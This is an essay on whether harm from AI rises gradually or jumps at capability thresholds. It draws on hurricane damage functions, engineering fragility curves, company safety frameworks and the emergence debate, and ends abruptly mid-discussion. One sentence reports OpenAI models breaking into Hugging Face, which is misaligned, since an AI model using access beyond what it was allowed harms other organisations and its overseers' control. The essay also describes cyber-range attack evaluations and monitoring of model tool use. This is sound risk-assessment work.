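# Does harm from AI rise gradually with capability or jump at thresholds?

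## What a damage function is, and what "smooth" and "threshold" mean

A damage function is a curve that gives the expected harm at each level of a hazard's strength. Expected harm is the average harm across all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Insurers use damage functions to price storm and earthquake coverage, and climate economists use them to estimate the cost of warming. People who study AI risk need one too, with AI capability as the measure of the hazard's strength, because any decision about how much caution a new model deserves depends on a guess about the curve's shape.

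Most of the argument concerns two shapes of damage function, smooth and threshold. On a smooth curve, a small rise in capability always brings a small rise in harm, so experience with one model is a fair guide to the next. A threshold curve stays low and then rises steeply within a narrow range of capability, so a developer may learn very little about the next model from the last harmless one. AI companies' safety policies also set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require stronger safeguards, but these are not evidence that harm itself has a threshold. A policy can set a sharp limit on a danger that rises gradually, as a speed limit does.

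### A hurricane curve

Catastrophe models offer the clearest examples, because building one requires writing the damage function down. In *Global Warming Effects on U.S. Hurricane Damage*, the climate scientist Emanuel (2011) asked how long a warming trend would take to show up in storm losses. He generated a thousand artificial centuries of hurricanes for each of several simulated climates and applied them to a database of insured property, grouped into 100 zones along the Gulf and East Coasts. A damage function converted each storm's wind speed in each zone into the fraction of property value lost, which he multiplied by the zone's insured value to get the loss in dollars.

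Emanuel chose the function to meet three requirements. Builders design for the winds they often meet, and a breeze of 20 knots does no damage at all, so the loss has to be zero up to some threshold speed. Above that speed he expected, on physical grounds, that damage would grow as the cube of the excess wind. And nobody can lose more than the whole of a building. The result is

f = v³ / (1 + v³), where v = max(V − V₀, 0) / (V½ − V₀)

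Here f is the fraction of value lost, V is the wind speed, V₀ is the speed at or below which no value is lost, and V½ is the speed at which half the value is lost. Emanuel set V₀ at 50 knots and V½ at 150 knots in his main version, and lowered V½ to 110 knots in a variant with more fragile property. When V = V½, the variable v equals 1 and f is one half.

| Wind speed | v (main version) | Loss if V½ = 150 knots | Loss if V½ = 110 knots |
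|---|---|---|---|
| 75 knots | 0.25 | 1.5% | 6.7% |
| 100 knots | 0.50 | 11% | 37% |
| 150 knots | 1.00 | 50% | 82% |

In a zone with $10 billion of insured property, the main version gives losses of about $154 million, $1.1 billion and $5 billion. Doubling the wind speed from 75 to 150 knots multiplies the loss by more than thirty.

This curve is smooth even though it has a threshold. Harm begins at 50 knots but doesn't jump there, and at 60 knots the loss is only a tenth of one percent. Much confusion about AI comes from switching between two meanings of "threshold", the point where harm begins and the point where it suddenly climbs steeply, when a curve can easily have either without the other.

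An onset can also be mistaken for a steep power law. Emanuel cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that US wind damage varies as the ninth power of wind speed, which would mean that a storm 10% stronger does about 2.4 times the damage. Emanuel's own curve uses a cube, but because only wind speed above 50 knots counts, the curve grows roughly as the seventh power of wind speed between 75 and 100 knots. An analyst who fits a single power law to data with a hidden onset will get a very high exponent, and may not be able to tell from the data which description is better.

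Calculating expected harm from the curve also requires the frequency of each wind speed. Suppose the $10 billion zone has a 10% chance each year of a 75-knot wind and a 1% chance of a 150-knot wind. The weaker storm contributes about $15 million a year to the expected loss and the stronger one $50 million, though it comes a tenth as often. Most of the expected harm comes from the rare, strong storms, so the estimate depends heavily on the part of the curve with the fewest observations. Mendelsohn, Emanuel and colleagues (2012) estimated that climate change would double the economic damage from tropical cyclones, and added that the result depends on the parameters of the damage function. Emanuel calls his functions highly idealised, and they ignore flooding, gustiness, wind direction and the duration of the storm. The shape is still partly an assumption for hurricanes, even after decades of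 insurance claims, so we should not expect to read the shape for AI directly from data.

### Width, from step to slope

Engineers use a related curve that makes the choice between "smooth" and "threshold" easier to state. A fragility curve gives the probability that a structure fails at each level of load, such as a bridge under shaking or a levee under rising water. ("Failure" means only that the structure no longer meets some stated standard of service. It need not collapse.) The form that OpenQuake's *Lognormal Fragility Functions*, a page of documentation for earthquake-risk software, describes as the most widely used in earthquake engineering is

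P(failure at x) = Φ( ln(x/θ) / β )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. The load is x, and θ is the load at which the probability of failure is one half. The logarithm measures the proportional distance between x and θ, and β sets how much that distance changes the probability. When β is small, nearly all of the rise happens in a narrow band around θ.

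At a load of 0.8θ, the logarithm of load/θ is −0.223. With β = 0.1, that is 2.23 standard deviations below the middle, and the probability of failure is about 1%. With β = 0.6, it is only 0.37 standard deviations below, and the probability is about 35%. A load of 1.25θ is equally far above the middle on the logarithmic scale. Increasing the load from 0.8θ to 1.25θ therefore raises the probability of failure from about 1% to 99% with β = 0.1, but only from about 35% to 65% with β = 0.6. If failure would cost $1 billion whatever the load, multiplying the probability of failure by $1 billion turns the fragility curve into a damage function. The expected harm at 0.8θ is then $13 million with β = 0.1 and $355 million with β = 0.6.

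The width of a curve is the range over which it climbs from low to high harm, and a pure step has zero width. For the chance of failure to rise from 10% to 90%, the load has to grow by about 29% when β is 0.1 and nearly fivefold when β is 0.6. *Beyond the Factor of Safety* (Schultz, Gouldby and colleagues, 2010), a review for the US Army Corps of Engineers, plots the same formula for values of β up to 1.5, where the load has to grow about 47-fold. Someone who believes in a threshold and someone who believes in a gradual rise can therefore accept the same equation and disagree about β, which is easier to resolve than a disagreement over the words "smooth" and "threshold".

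Schultz and colleagues assign the step to brittle, well-understood systems and the S-shape to systems that are elastic, complex or poorly understood. A gentle slope can therefore reflect either the system itself or our limited knowledge of it. A levee may give way at one exact water level, but its fragility curve will still be wide if the engineers do not know that level. A better soil survey would narrow the curve without changing the levee. The Corps' 1991 guidance relied on engineers' judgment. They were to pick one water level at which they put the chance of failure at about 15%, another at which they put it at about 85%, and draw a straight line between the two. A wide curve of this kind is compatible with a sharp threshold at an unknown level. The same holds for any AI damage function that someone draws by averaging expert opinions.

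Fragility curves entered risk assessment around 1980 through studies of earthquakes at nuclear power plants. Nuclear safety specialists call the narrow case a "cliff edge effect", which the glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency defines as an instance of severely abnormal conditions caused by "an abrupt transition from one status ..." after a small deviation in a parameter or a small variation in an input. For example, a flood wall keeps out water that stays a centimetre below its crest, but water a little above the crest may reach the pumps and the emergency power supply together. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, the agency revised its requirements for safety assessment, and slides from a 2024 training course at Tokai University list a margin to avoid cliff-edge effects among the additions. The margin is needed because slightly underestimating the load does little harm when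 the curve is wide but may lead to total loss when it is narrow.

### Three questions about sudden change

With AI, "sudden" can describe several different relationships. One is between capability and the scale of training that produces it, measured in computing power, data or model size. Another is between capability and the harm it causes once people have access to it. "Sudden" can also describe how quickly scale, capability or harm changes over time.

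One question is whether capability jumps as models scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines scores from 38 benchmarks (standard tests) into one capability number for each of 179 models. This number rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. In three families of Meta's Llama models, ten times the compute raised it by about 0.4 units on average. Particular abilities could still appear abruptly within such an overall trend. Whether they do is the subject of the dispute about emergence, the appearance in larger models of an ability that smaller ones lack.

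Whether harm jumps as capability rises is a separate matter, and this is the damage function proper. For misuse such as hacking, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected harm from one type of attack as a product:

expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

A more capable model might raise any of these factors, and the uplift from AI is their product with AI minus their product without it. Whether capability rises smoothly or jumps doesn't determine whether harm does. Capability could rise steadily and reach a level where harm increases sharply, or it could jump in a skill that is of no use to an attacker.

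Harm over calendar time is the only one of the three relations that the public experiences directly. Write s(t) for the scale of training at time t, C for the curve from scale to capability and D for the damage function. Leaving aside changes in access and defence, harm at time t is D(C(s(t))). By the chain rule, its rate of growth is the product of the slope of D, the slope of C and the speed at which developers scale up, so a sudden rise in harm could come from any of the three. It could also come from release schedules, because new models arrive on particular days, which is enough to put steps in a graph of almost any measure related to AI over time. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built an index of the price of AI services at constant quality and found that February and September 2025, when new models entered the market, accounted for half of the index's cumulative change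 over a year and a half.

A change in the speed of AI progress is also easy to mistake for a threshold. Ho and colleagues fitted a bent line to the capability of leading models and found that the rate of improvement rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in April 2024. This acceleration doesn't show whether an extra unit of capability does more damage than the one before. Even with a smooth damage function, harm would have grown faster after the bend because capability was growing faster.

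### The missing unit of capability

Emanuel could draw his curve because wind speed has equal units. The step from 50 to 60 knots is the same size as the step from 100 to 110, and zero means still air. Capability has no such unit. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) presents measurement as a mapping from relations among things in the world, such as "is at least as capable as" among AI systems, to relations among numbers. If the facts determine only the order of the systems, the scale is ordinal, and any renumbering that keeps the order is equally good. An interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, also fixes the relative size of gaps, so only the zero and the unit can change. Wind speed is on a ratio scale, which fixes the zero too.

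If we relabel each level of capability with the amount of harm it produces, any continuous, rising curve of harm against capability becomes a straight line. Other relabellings turn the same curve into something close to a cliff or a plateau. So on an ordinal scale, "harm rises steeply with capability" has no meaning until someone justifies the spacing of the horizontal axis.

Published measures differ in exactly this way. The scale of Ho and colleagues has an arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit, and they suggest reading it in "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps", after two of OpenAI's models. They score GPT-4 at 1.60, o1-mini at 2.16 and GPT-5 at 2.65, so o1-mini stands about half way between the other two. They also fit a formula that converts their number C into a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate (here 50%):

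time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 C − 4.58)

This gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 30 minutes for o1-mini and 3 hours for GPT-5. Measured in minutes, o1-mini has covered 15% of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. If harm were proportional to the time horizon, plotting it against minutes would give a straight line. Plotting the same harm from the same models against the capability score would put about 15% of the increase in the first half of the interval and 85% in the second, and a reader would suspect a threshold.

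Each doubling of the time horizon may not be an equal step in capability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used data on 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems from METR, the research group that introduced the measure. They estimated how hard each task is for AI from the pattern of successes and failures, and compared that difficulty with the time a human needs. Difficulty rises nearly in line with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but it is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They also see no prior reason to expect the present pattern to hold for longer tasks. Their own difficulty scale depends on the statistical model they chose, and its zero point and unit are arbitrary.

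Agreeing on which model is better does not settle how far apart the models are on a capability scale. Zhu fitted a scale twice, once with ten linking benchmarks and once without six that showed signs of contamination (their questions may have leaked into training data). The two versions ranked the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.998. Yet switching versions roughly halved the capability term in his price calculation, which reduced the estimated yearly fall in prices by 0.40 to 0.51 log units under two of his three statistical treatments. Under the third, the change was smaller and could have been zero. Zhu was studying prices rather than harm, but a damage function also depends on the spacing of its horizontal axis.

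This problem arose in an attempt to estimate an AI damage function directly. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a project led by the non-profit SaferAI, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled the expected yearly loss from nine kinds of cyberattack as a function of benchmark scores. For one of them, ransomware against small firms, nine security experts estimated how the number of attackers, the chance of success and the damage would change as AI became able to solve harder test problems. The estimates rose more sharply along one benchmark, BountyBench, than along the other, Cybench. BountyBench may be more relevant to the factors it informed, but Murray and colleagues also point out that the five problems they took from it may cover a wider range of difficulty. In that case, each step along that axis is a larger increase in difficulty, and the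 steeper rise is an artefact. For the full set of nine scenarios, they report results at three levels of capability: no AI, the best AI of late 2025, and an AI that solves everything in the benchmarks. Three points can show that harm rises, but not whether it rises gradually or jumps.

### Measuring width in models

A true discontinuity, such as harm jumping from $1 million to $1 billion at a single level of capability, remains a discontinuity under any continuous rescaling of capability. But no finite set of models could establish that such a jump exists, because a very steep slope between two neighbouring models would fit the observations equally well.

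It is better to compare the width of the rise with the gap between successive models, because the harm people do with each model doesn't depend on the numbers anyone assigns to it. If a tenth of the eventual rise in harm has happened by one release and nine tenths by the next, the rise is narrower than the gap. For practical purposes it is a step, even if the underlying curve is continuous, because nobody had an intermediate model that could have served as a warning.

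The fragility formula shows how much this comparison matters. Suppose x is a model's time horizon and each new model doubles it, so that one model is at 0.7θ and the next is at 1.4θ. With β = 0.1, the probability of failure rises from under 0.1% to over 99.9% in a single release. With β = 0.6, it rises from 28% to 71%, and the 28% risk at the earlier model is already ample warning. Relabelling the horizontal axis doesn't change these probabilities.

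Real data of this kind exist for one factor in harm, the probability that an attack succeeds. Anterola and colleagues collect results from a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which testers see whether a model can carry out a whole attack, in this case a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed the attack in none of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, both released in April, completed it in 2 of 10 and 6 of 10. The success rate looks as if it rose from zero to a majority within two months, over a range of capability about as narrow as the gap between models. But ten attempts are too few to measure the rate precisely. A model that fails all ten could still have a true success rate of up to about 30%, and Anterola and colleagues put the range for 2 out of 10 at roughly 3% to 56%. They also multiply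 the success rate by the number of attempts and the harm per success, neither of which need rise with it.

Developers partly control the size of the gap between models. A developer who tests intermediate versions during training makes the gap smaller and may find a gradual rise where the finished models showed a jump. Success on this range also grows with the logarithm of the number of tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) that testers allow, with no plateau so far, so a model that never finishes the attack with 100 million tokens may finish it with more. Anterola and colleagues therefore want testers to fix the token budget and the test setup before anyone counts completions.

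## Capability thresholds in company safety frameworks

A capability threshold is a rule, based on a guess about future harm, that a company can apply to its next model. The company starts with a threat model, which describes who would do the harm and how, such as a person with modest training making a biological weapon with a chatbot's guidance. It then names the ability that would make this threat serious, tests each new model for it, and commits in advance to safeguards that must be in place once a model has it. As Anthropic explained in 2025, the threshold determines when to strengthen protections, and the required safeguards determine the standard they must meet.

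METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares twelve companies' policies, lists capability thresholds in nine of them and conditions for halting development in eight. The companies explain little about how they chose their thresholds, so most of the evidence about what a threshold means has to come from its wording and from what the company does when a model gets near it.

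### What the wordings imply

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels, down from four in its first version. OpenAI says High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm and Critical capability could open unprecedented new ones. OpenAI was still applying these levels in August 2026. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and the table uses their September 2025 wording. Anthropic has no cyber threshold, so the table gives its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, from the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

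| Threshold | What a model has to be able to do | What the line measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, cyber | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the search for useful flaws and their exploitation | Ability |
| OpenAI Critical, cyber | Find unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and build working exploits without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal | Ability |
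| Google DeepMind critical level, cyber | Give enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Added harm |
| Anthropic, known weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and deploy weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Added success |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Stand in for world-leading specialists, so that a well-funded team could design and deploy a new weapon | Added success |

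OpenAI defines its thresholds by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind defines its threshold by how much harm the model would add. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model can therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. Setting a limit on added harm doesn't show whether harm rises gradually or jumps, because either kind of curve will cross the limit if it rises far enough.

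OpenAI's High level assumes that something scarce, such as skilled labour, now limits the number of attacks. If a model supplies it, attempts per year can grow, and the damage function should bend upwards at about that point. How sharply it bends depends on whether the bottleneck disappears all at once and on what the next bottleneck is. The phrase "new pathways" in the Critical level suggests that a kind of harm that was previously close to zero begins there, though it need not rise steeply, as in Emanuel's hurricane curve.

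Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons comes closest to describing a sudden jump in harm. Anthropic considers the expertise of a small number of specialists, perhaps hundreds of people, to be the main barrier to new weapons with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. The threshold depends on whether a model would let a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes do what would otherwise require recruiting one of these specialists. If expertise is the main barrier, expected harm should stay low until a model can provide it and then rise steeply. But testing a model cannot confirm that lack of expertise is what makes weapons programmes fail, since a team with perfect advice could still fail at the laboratory work.

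Nearly all of these definitions also depend on words of degree, such as "many", "significantly" and "reasonably". One model may break into a few hardened systems and a later one into many, but the definition gives no number at which "a few" becomes "many".

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, asks a company to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk. The tiers have to refer to capabilities, though a company may add risk estimates, and at least one tier has to lie beyond what the model has reached. A company whose model reaches the top tier therefore has to add a higher one. Because the placement of that tier depends on what the company's current models can do, it would be a coincidence if harm jumped there.

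In April 2026 Google DeepMind (2025) updated its earlier announcement to introduce "tracked capability levels". According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the change, these levels trigger proportionate assessment and mitigation when a risk becomes significant but before it is critical. Anthropic suggests that earlier thresholds with milder requirements might also make sense for automated AI research. Intermediate levels fit a gradual rise in harm well, because they let protections increase with risk. They are also compatible with a sudden jump, because a company that does not know where the jump will occur would also want to start early.

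### A jump in harm, or only a trigger

A capability threshold can be read as factual, meaning that the company has found a level of ability at which harm jumps. It can also be read as administrative, meaning that harm rises steadily and the company has picked a point at which to act because a rule needs a trigger. A simple calculation shows why we cannot tell which reading is right from the threshold alone.

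If a successful attack would cause a loss of $1 billion and a company will accept an expected loss of up to $50 million, the fragility formula from the previous section puts the company's capability threshold at 0.85θ on the narrow curve (β = 0.1) and 0.37θ on the wide curve (β = 0.6). Both curves give a definite threshold, but a model 10% above it carries an expected loss of about $245 million on the narrow curve and about $69 million on the wide one.

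Anthropic's account of its revisions mostly supports the view that its thresholds are administrative choices rather than points where risk jumps. Its first policy treated an AI system's ability to replicate and survive autonomously as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic reduced this to a "checkpoint" for further testing. It explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought the abilities it had first considered would require the stronger standard. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to prepare tests one safety level ahead because, it said, capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". This is evidence against the idea that AI risk rises in steps across all domains at once, though each dangerous ability could still increase steeply on its own.

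Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment of misaligned AI that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. This concerns how capabilities depend on training, and it leaves open whether harm rises gradually or jumps as capabilities increase.

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) argues for setting capability thresholds, and his argument holds whether harm rises gradually or jumps. A tripwire is the capability X in a commitment of the form "if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place", with a promise to delay deployment or development if necessary. Some mitigations, such as refusals that no user can talk a model out of, or security that keeps out determined thieves, take long preparation and perhaps new inventions. A company that insists on them too early holds up useful products,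 and one that waits for clear proof of danger may not have time to build them. A tripwire lets the company prepare now and take on the full burden only when a model makes it necessary. A mitigation that is quick and cheap doesn't need a tripwire, because the company can apply it as soon as the risk looks plausible.

This argument holds even if risk rises smoothly. When a safeguard is expensive and can't be introduced in parts, it makes sense to set a threshold for adopting it, much as a town decides on a particular day to build a flood wall although its flood risk has been growing for years.

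Karnofsky's conditions for a good tripwire, however, favour hazards whose harm rises steeply. He looks for threats with a non-trivial chance of doing more than $100 billion of damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion, even after society has responded to the first signs of trouble. Large-scale fraud might fail this test, because early cases could lead banks to invest in better detection, including AI detection, before losses became very large. The dangers that remain on his list are those where early, small losses may give too little warning. So even if every tripwire marked a real jump, we could not conclude that harm from AI usually jumps, because Karnofsky has screened out many of the gradual cases.

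He also acknowledges that his tripwires involve a lot of guesswork. At the end of 2024, no company had explained its method for choosing tripwires, and no in-depth public threat model supported the ones he proposed. He thought companies should set tripwires anyway and improve them later, since they were not waiting for a full analysis before building more capable systems. That is a reasonable answer to the objection that it was too early to set them, but tripwires chosen this way are weak evidence about where harm begins.

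### Setting the line by risk

A risk threshold is a limit set directly on the probability and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) draws on industries that have used such thresholds for decades. Under US aviation rules, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. These limits are administrative lines on a continuous scale, and regulators do not claim that harm jumps at them.

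For AI, Koessler and colleagues propose that a company, or preferably a regulator, first decide how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then model how an AI system's abilities could lead to harm, and use this risk model to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit with given safeguards in place. That level becomes the capability threshold. The $50 million calculation above is a simplified version of this procedure, which requires at least a rough damage function. In day-to-day decisions, the company would still rely mainly on capability tests, because they are easier to carry out than risk estimates.

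This method is attractive because it separates how much harm a model would do from how much harm is tolerable, two questions that a capability threshold combines. It also makes it harder for a company to wait for the results before deciding how much harm it will tolerate. Koessler and colleagues add that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to make that decision.

SaferAI, the non-profit that led the cyber risk modelling by Murray and colleagues, objects that if-then rules do not measure risk. A company can test for an ability, find it and apply the promised safeguard without estimating how likely a catastrophe was before or after. Koessler and colleagues similarly write that it is unclear whether companies' thresholds keep risk at an acceptable level. A company that has never estimated the harm on either side of its threshold has no grounds for saying that harm jumps there.

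One argument against basing decisions on risk estimates is that the estimates are still too unreliable. Anterola and colleagues, who try to translate the cyber thresholds into expected harm, start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The baseline is therefore uncertain by a factor of ten, even before they estimate what AI adds. As a lower bound, they use the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024, about a thirtieth of their central estimate. They describe their values for attack volumes, success rates and the effect of access restrictions as illustrative assumptions. For biological weapons, they conclude that the evidence is too thin to support any number. Koessler and colleagues mention a further danger, that a hard limit on estimated risk would give companies a reason to produce low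 estimates.

The reply justifies caution about deciding whether to release a model solely on the basis of a risk estimate, but it is less convincing as a reason not to estimate risk at all. A company that sets its threshold at one level of ability rather than a slightly lower one has already made a judgement about risk, and writing it down would let others check it. Even an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten could show that one threshold allows a thousand times more expected harm than another. Koessler and colleagues propose a compromise in which companies use risk estimates to help set thresholds and capability tests to determine when a model has crossed them. This seems about right given the current evidence.

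### How the lines have held up

The first important test came in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter "AI Safety Level 3" protections. The threshold for these was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use weapons of mass destruction. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that a user could try to synthesise something like COVID and that the company's modelling suggested "this might be possible". But Anthropic had already decided to apply the protections to its next top model whether or not it had established that they were necessary, because it wanted to be ready early and to start improving them in use. The date the safeguards were introduced therefore shouldn't be taken as the date a model crossed the threshold.

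Under this precautionary classification, the company treats a model as dangerous because it cannot show that the model is safe. Karnofsky's account of testing explains why such cases are likely to become more common. Easy tests, such as questions about biology, are reassuring only while models fail them. A model that passes may still be far from able to help anyone build a weapon. To find out whether it can, a company would need what Karnofsky calls a limit eval, the hardest relevant test anyone could practically run, such as having a model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. Such tests are slow and expensive, so there is a wide range of capability in which models pass the easy tests but nobody has completed the hard ones. The width of that range reflects the state of testing and could be large even if harm rose in a single jump at one level of capability.

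The wording of Anthropic's upper biological threshold also caused problems. An earlier version concerned help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Because help varies in degree, that wording, read literally, could cover any model that is really useful to trained biologists. In May 2026 Anthropic adopted the current wording, which concerns replacing scarce specialists. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record kept by a service that monitors company documents, quotes Anthropic as saying that the change clarified its original intent and that its past arguments for why models fell short would still hold. Anthropic later judged that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 fell below the upper threshold, but still added protections against novel weapons.

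The blogger thezvi, in his 2026 commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds the new scenario a reasonable main concern but worries that Anthropic will overlook other routes to a novel weapon. He also expects companies to alter or ignore a threshold that a model crosses only technically, and to act on a plainly dangerous model even if it technically falls short. If he is right, companies base their decisions on a broader judgement of danger, which the published threshold only approximates. This makes safety policy more flexible but commitments weaker, since a company under pressure to release a model can always argue that it crossed the threshold only technically. The same difficulty affects the threshold for automated AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had met this threshold on the basis of expected rather than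 observed progress.

The consequences of crossing a threshold have also become less fixed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot follow alone. It argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. It also no longer lists required controls for future models, and instead requires a strong argument that the risk is contained.

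The companies disagree about whether to set a threshold for cyber capabilities at all. Anthropic wrote in its May 2025 policy that the ability to enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks could pose serious risks, but that the exact threshold and the required safeguards were not yet clear. It dropped the category in its February 2026 rewrite without settling the question and has not restored it in the July version, although it still tests its models' cyber abilities. Thezvi finds it odd to leave cyber out of the main threat models, but grants that one could argue it is not catastrophic enough on its own. Anthropic's policy covers only the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Its disagreement with OpenAI may therefore be about how severe a harm must be to count, and the two companies could still agree on how harm rises with capability.

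OpenAI's cyber threshold, by contrast, contributed to a slowdown in its development work. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model then in development. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by reward, on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold on August 18. OpenAI attributed the slowdown both to Astra and to a separate incident in which other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts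 AI models. As a direct result of the classification, OpenAI began after August 7 to monitor every use of Astra with tools, which it had previously required only for training and tests. It estimates that its monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

By September 1, OpenAI had gone from saying it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level to concluding that it had. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* credits the change to further evidence and evaluations. Astra was the first model the company placed at that level. The uncertainty had lasted less than four weeks, and the most burdensome precautions had already begun by then. A rule requiring proof before acting would have left Astra's development under weaker security during those weeks.

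The episode also shows that a change of category is weak evidence about how harm rises with capability. OpenAI's label moved from High to Critical between one model and the next, and its *Safety overview*, published with GPT-6 Astra, calls the model "a significant step up in cyber capabilities". But a two-level scale can register only a jump or no change. Two models on either side of the Critical threshold would get different labels whether their capabilities were close or far apart. To learn how much the potential for harm rose, we would need results from both models on the same graded tests, including cyber ranges, and then an estimate of how many real attacks the extra capability makes possible.

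Losses after the release will not settle the matter either, because OpenAI strengthened its protections before launch. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company also planned to restrict the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. Low losses could mean that the model adds little danger, or that it is very dangerous but its safeguards work.

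## Do abilities appear suddenly, and can they be predicted?

A company that tests each new model against a capability threshold relies on earlier models for warning. How much warning they give depends on how capability grows with scale. Researchers have debated this since 2022 under the name "emergence". They disagree about whether abilities appear suddenly and whether anyone could have predicted them. An ability that appears suddenly is a much smaller problem if someone forecast the date a year ahead.

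### Sudden abilities or strict marking

Jason Wei and colleagues started the dispute with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They compared models of different sizes from several families, including GPT-3, PaLM and Chinchilla, and found many tasks on which accuracy stayed near chance up to some scale and then rose well above it. They listed 137 such abilities, which they called emergent, and said that nobody could have predicted them by extending the trend from smaller models. For example, small models seemed unable to do modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders, as on a clock face). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) puts the start of the sudden rise in accuracy on this task at about 10²² operations of training computation.

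The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives a starker example from a study by Deep Ganguli and colleagues. A model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. The last model is more than 13 times the size of the one before it, with no model in between, so accuracy could have jumped at one size in that gap or risen gradually across it.

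In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that the suddenness came mostly from how the tasks were marked. Many tasks gave no partial credit, so an answer with one wrong digit counted the same as gibberish. To illustrate, suppose every answer has a hidden score, and the test marks an answer correct only if that score is above 60. The average hidden score rises by five points with each new model, and individual scores vary around that average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of five points.

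| Model | Average hidden score | Answers above the pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.003% |
| 2 | 45 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 50 | 2% |
| 4 | 55 | 16% |
| 5 | 60 | 50% |
| 6 | 65 | 84% |
| 7 | 70 | 98% |

Every model improved on the one before by the same five points, but someone who saw only the last column would conclude that the first three models had almost no ability and that it then appeared within three releases. The more the scores spread, the more gradually the pass rate rises, and β has much the same effect in the fragility formula. With a standard deviation of 15 points instead of five, the first model would already pass 9% of the time and the last only 75%, so the rise would look gradual.

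The size of the test matters too. On a test of 100 questions, the second model in the table would most likely pass none and look incapable. On 10,000 questions it would pass about 13. Schaeffer and colleagues varied both the scoring and the number of questions when they tested GPT-3's arithmetic. When they marked answers by how many tokens someone would have to change to correct them, the gains looked smooth. When they kept the original all-or-nothing marking but used many more questions, even the weaker models scored above chance. They also made abilities seem to appear suddenly in image-processing networks by choosing the scoring rule.

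Wei and colleagues had already found that the probability models assigned to the right answer usually rose smoothly, even where accuracy jumped. They also reported exceptions, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation, where scores still jumped when answers could earn partial credit.

Berti and colleagues think the reply claims too much. They argue that counting changed tokens is an odd way to score arithmetic, because a model that gives 2724 for 4237 + 5487 is only one token away from the right answer, 9724, but is wrong by 7,000. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that most scoring rules in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, showed no emergence, but they defined emergence very strictly. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get 8.5 on their emergence index, far below the cutoff of 100.

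The objection about the cutoff seems right, since most readers would call a rise from 20% to 90% a jump.

 

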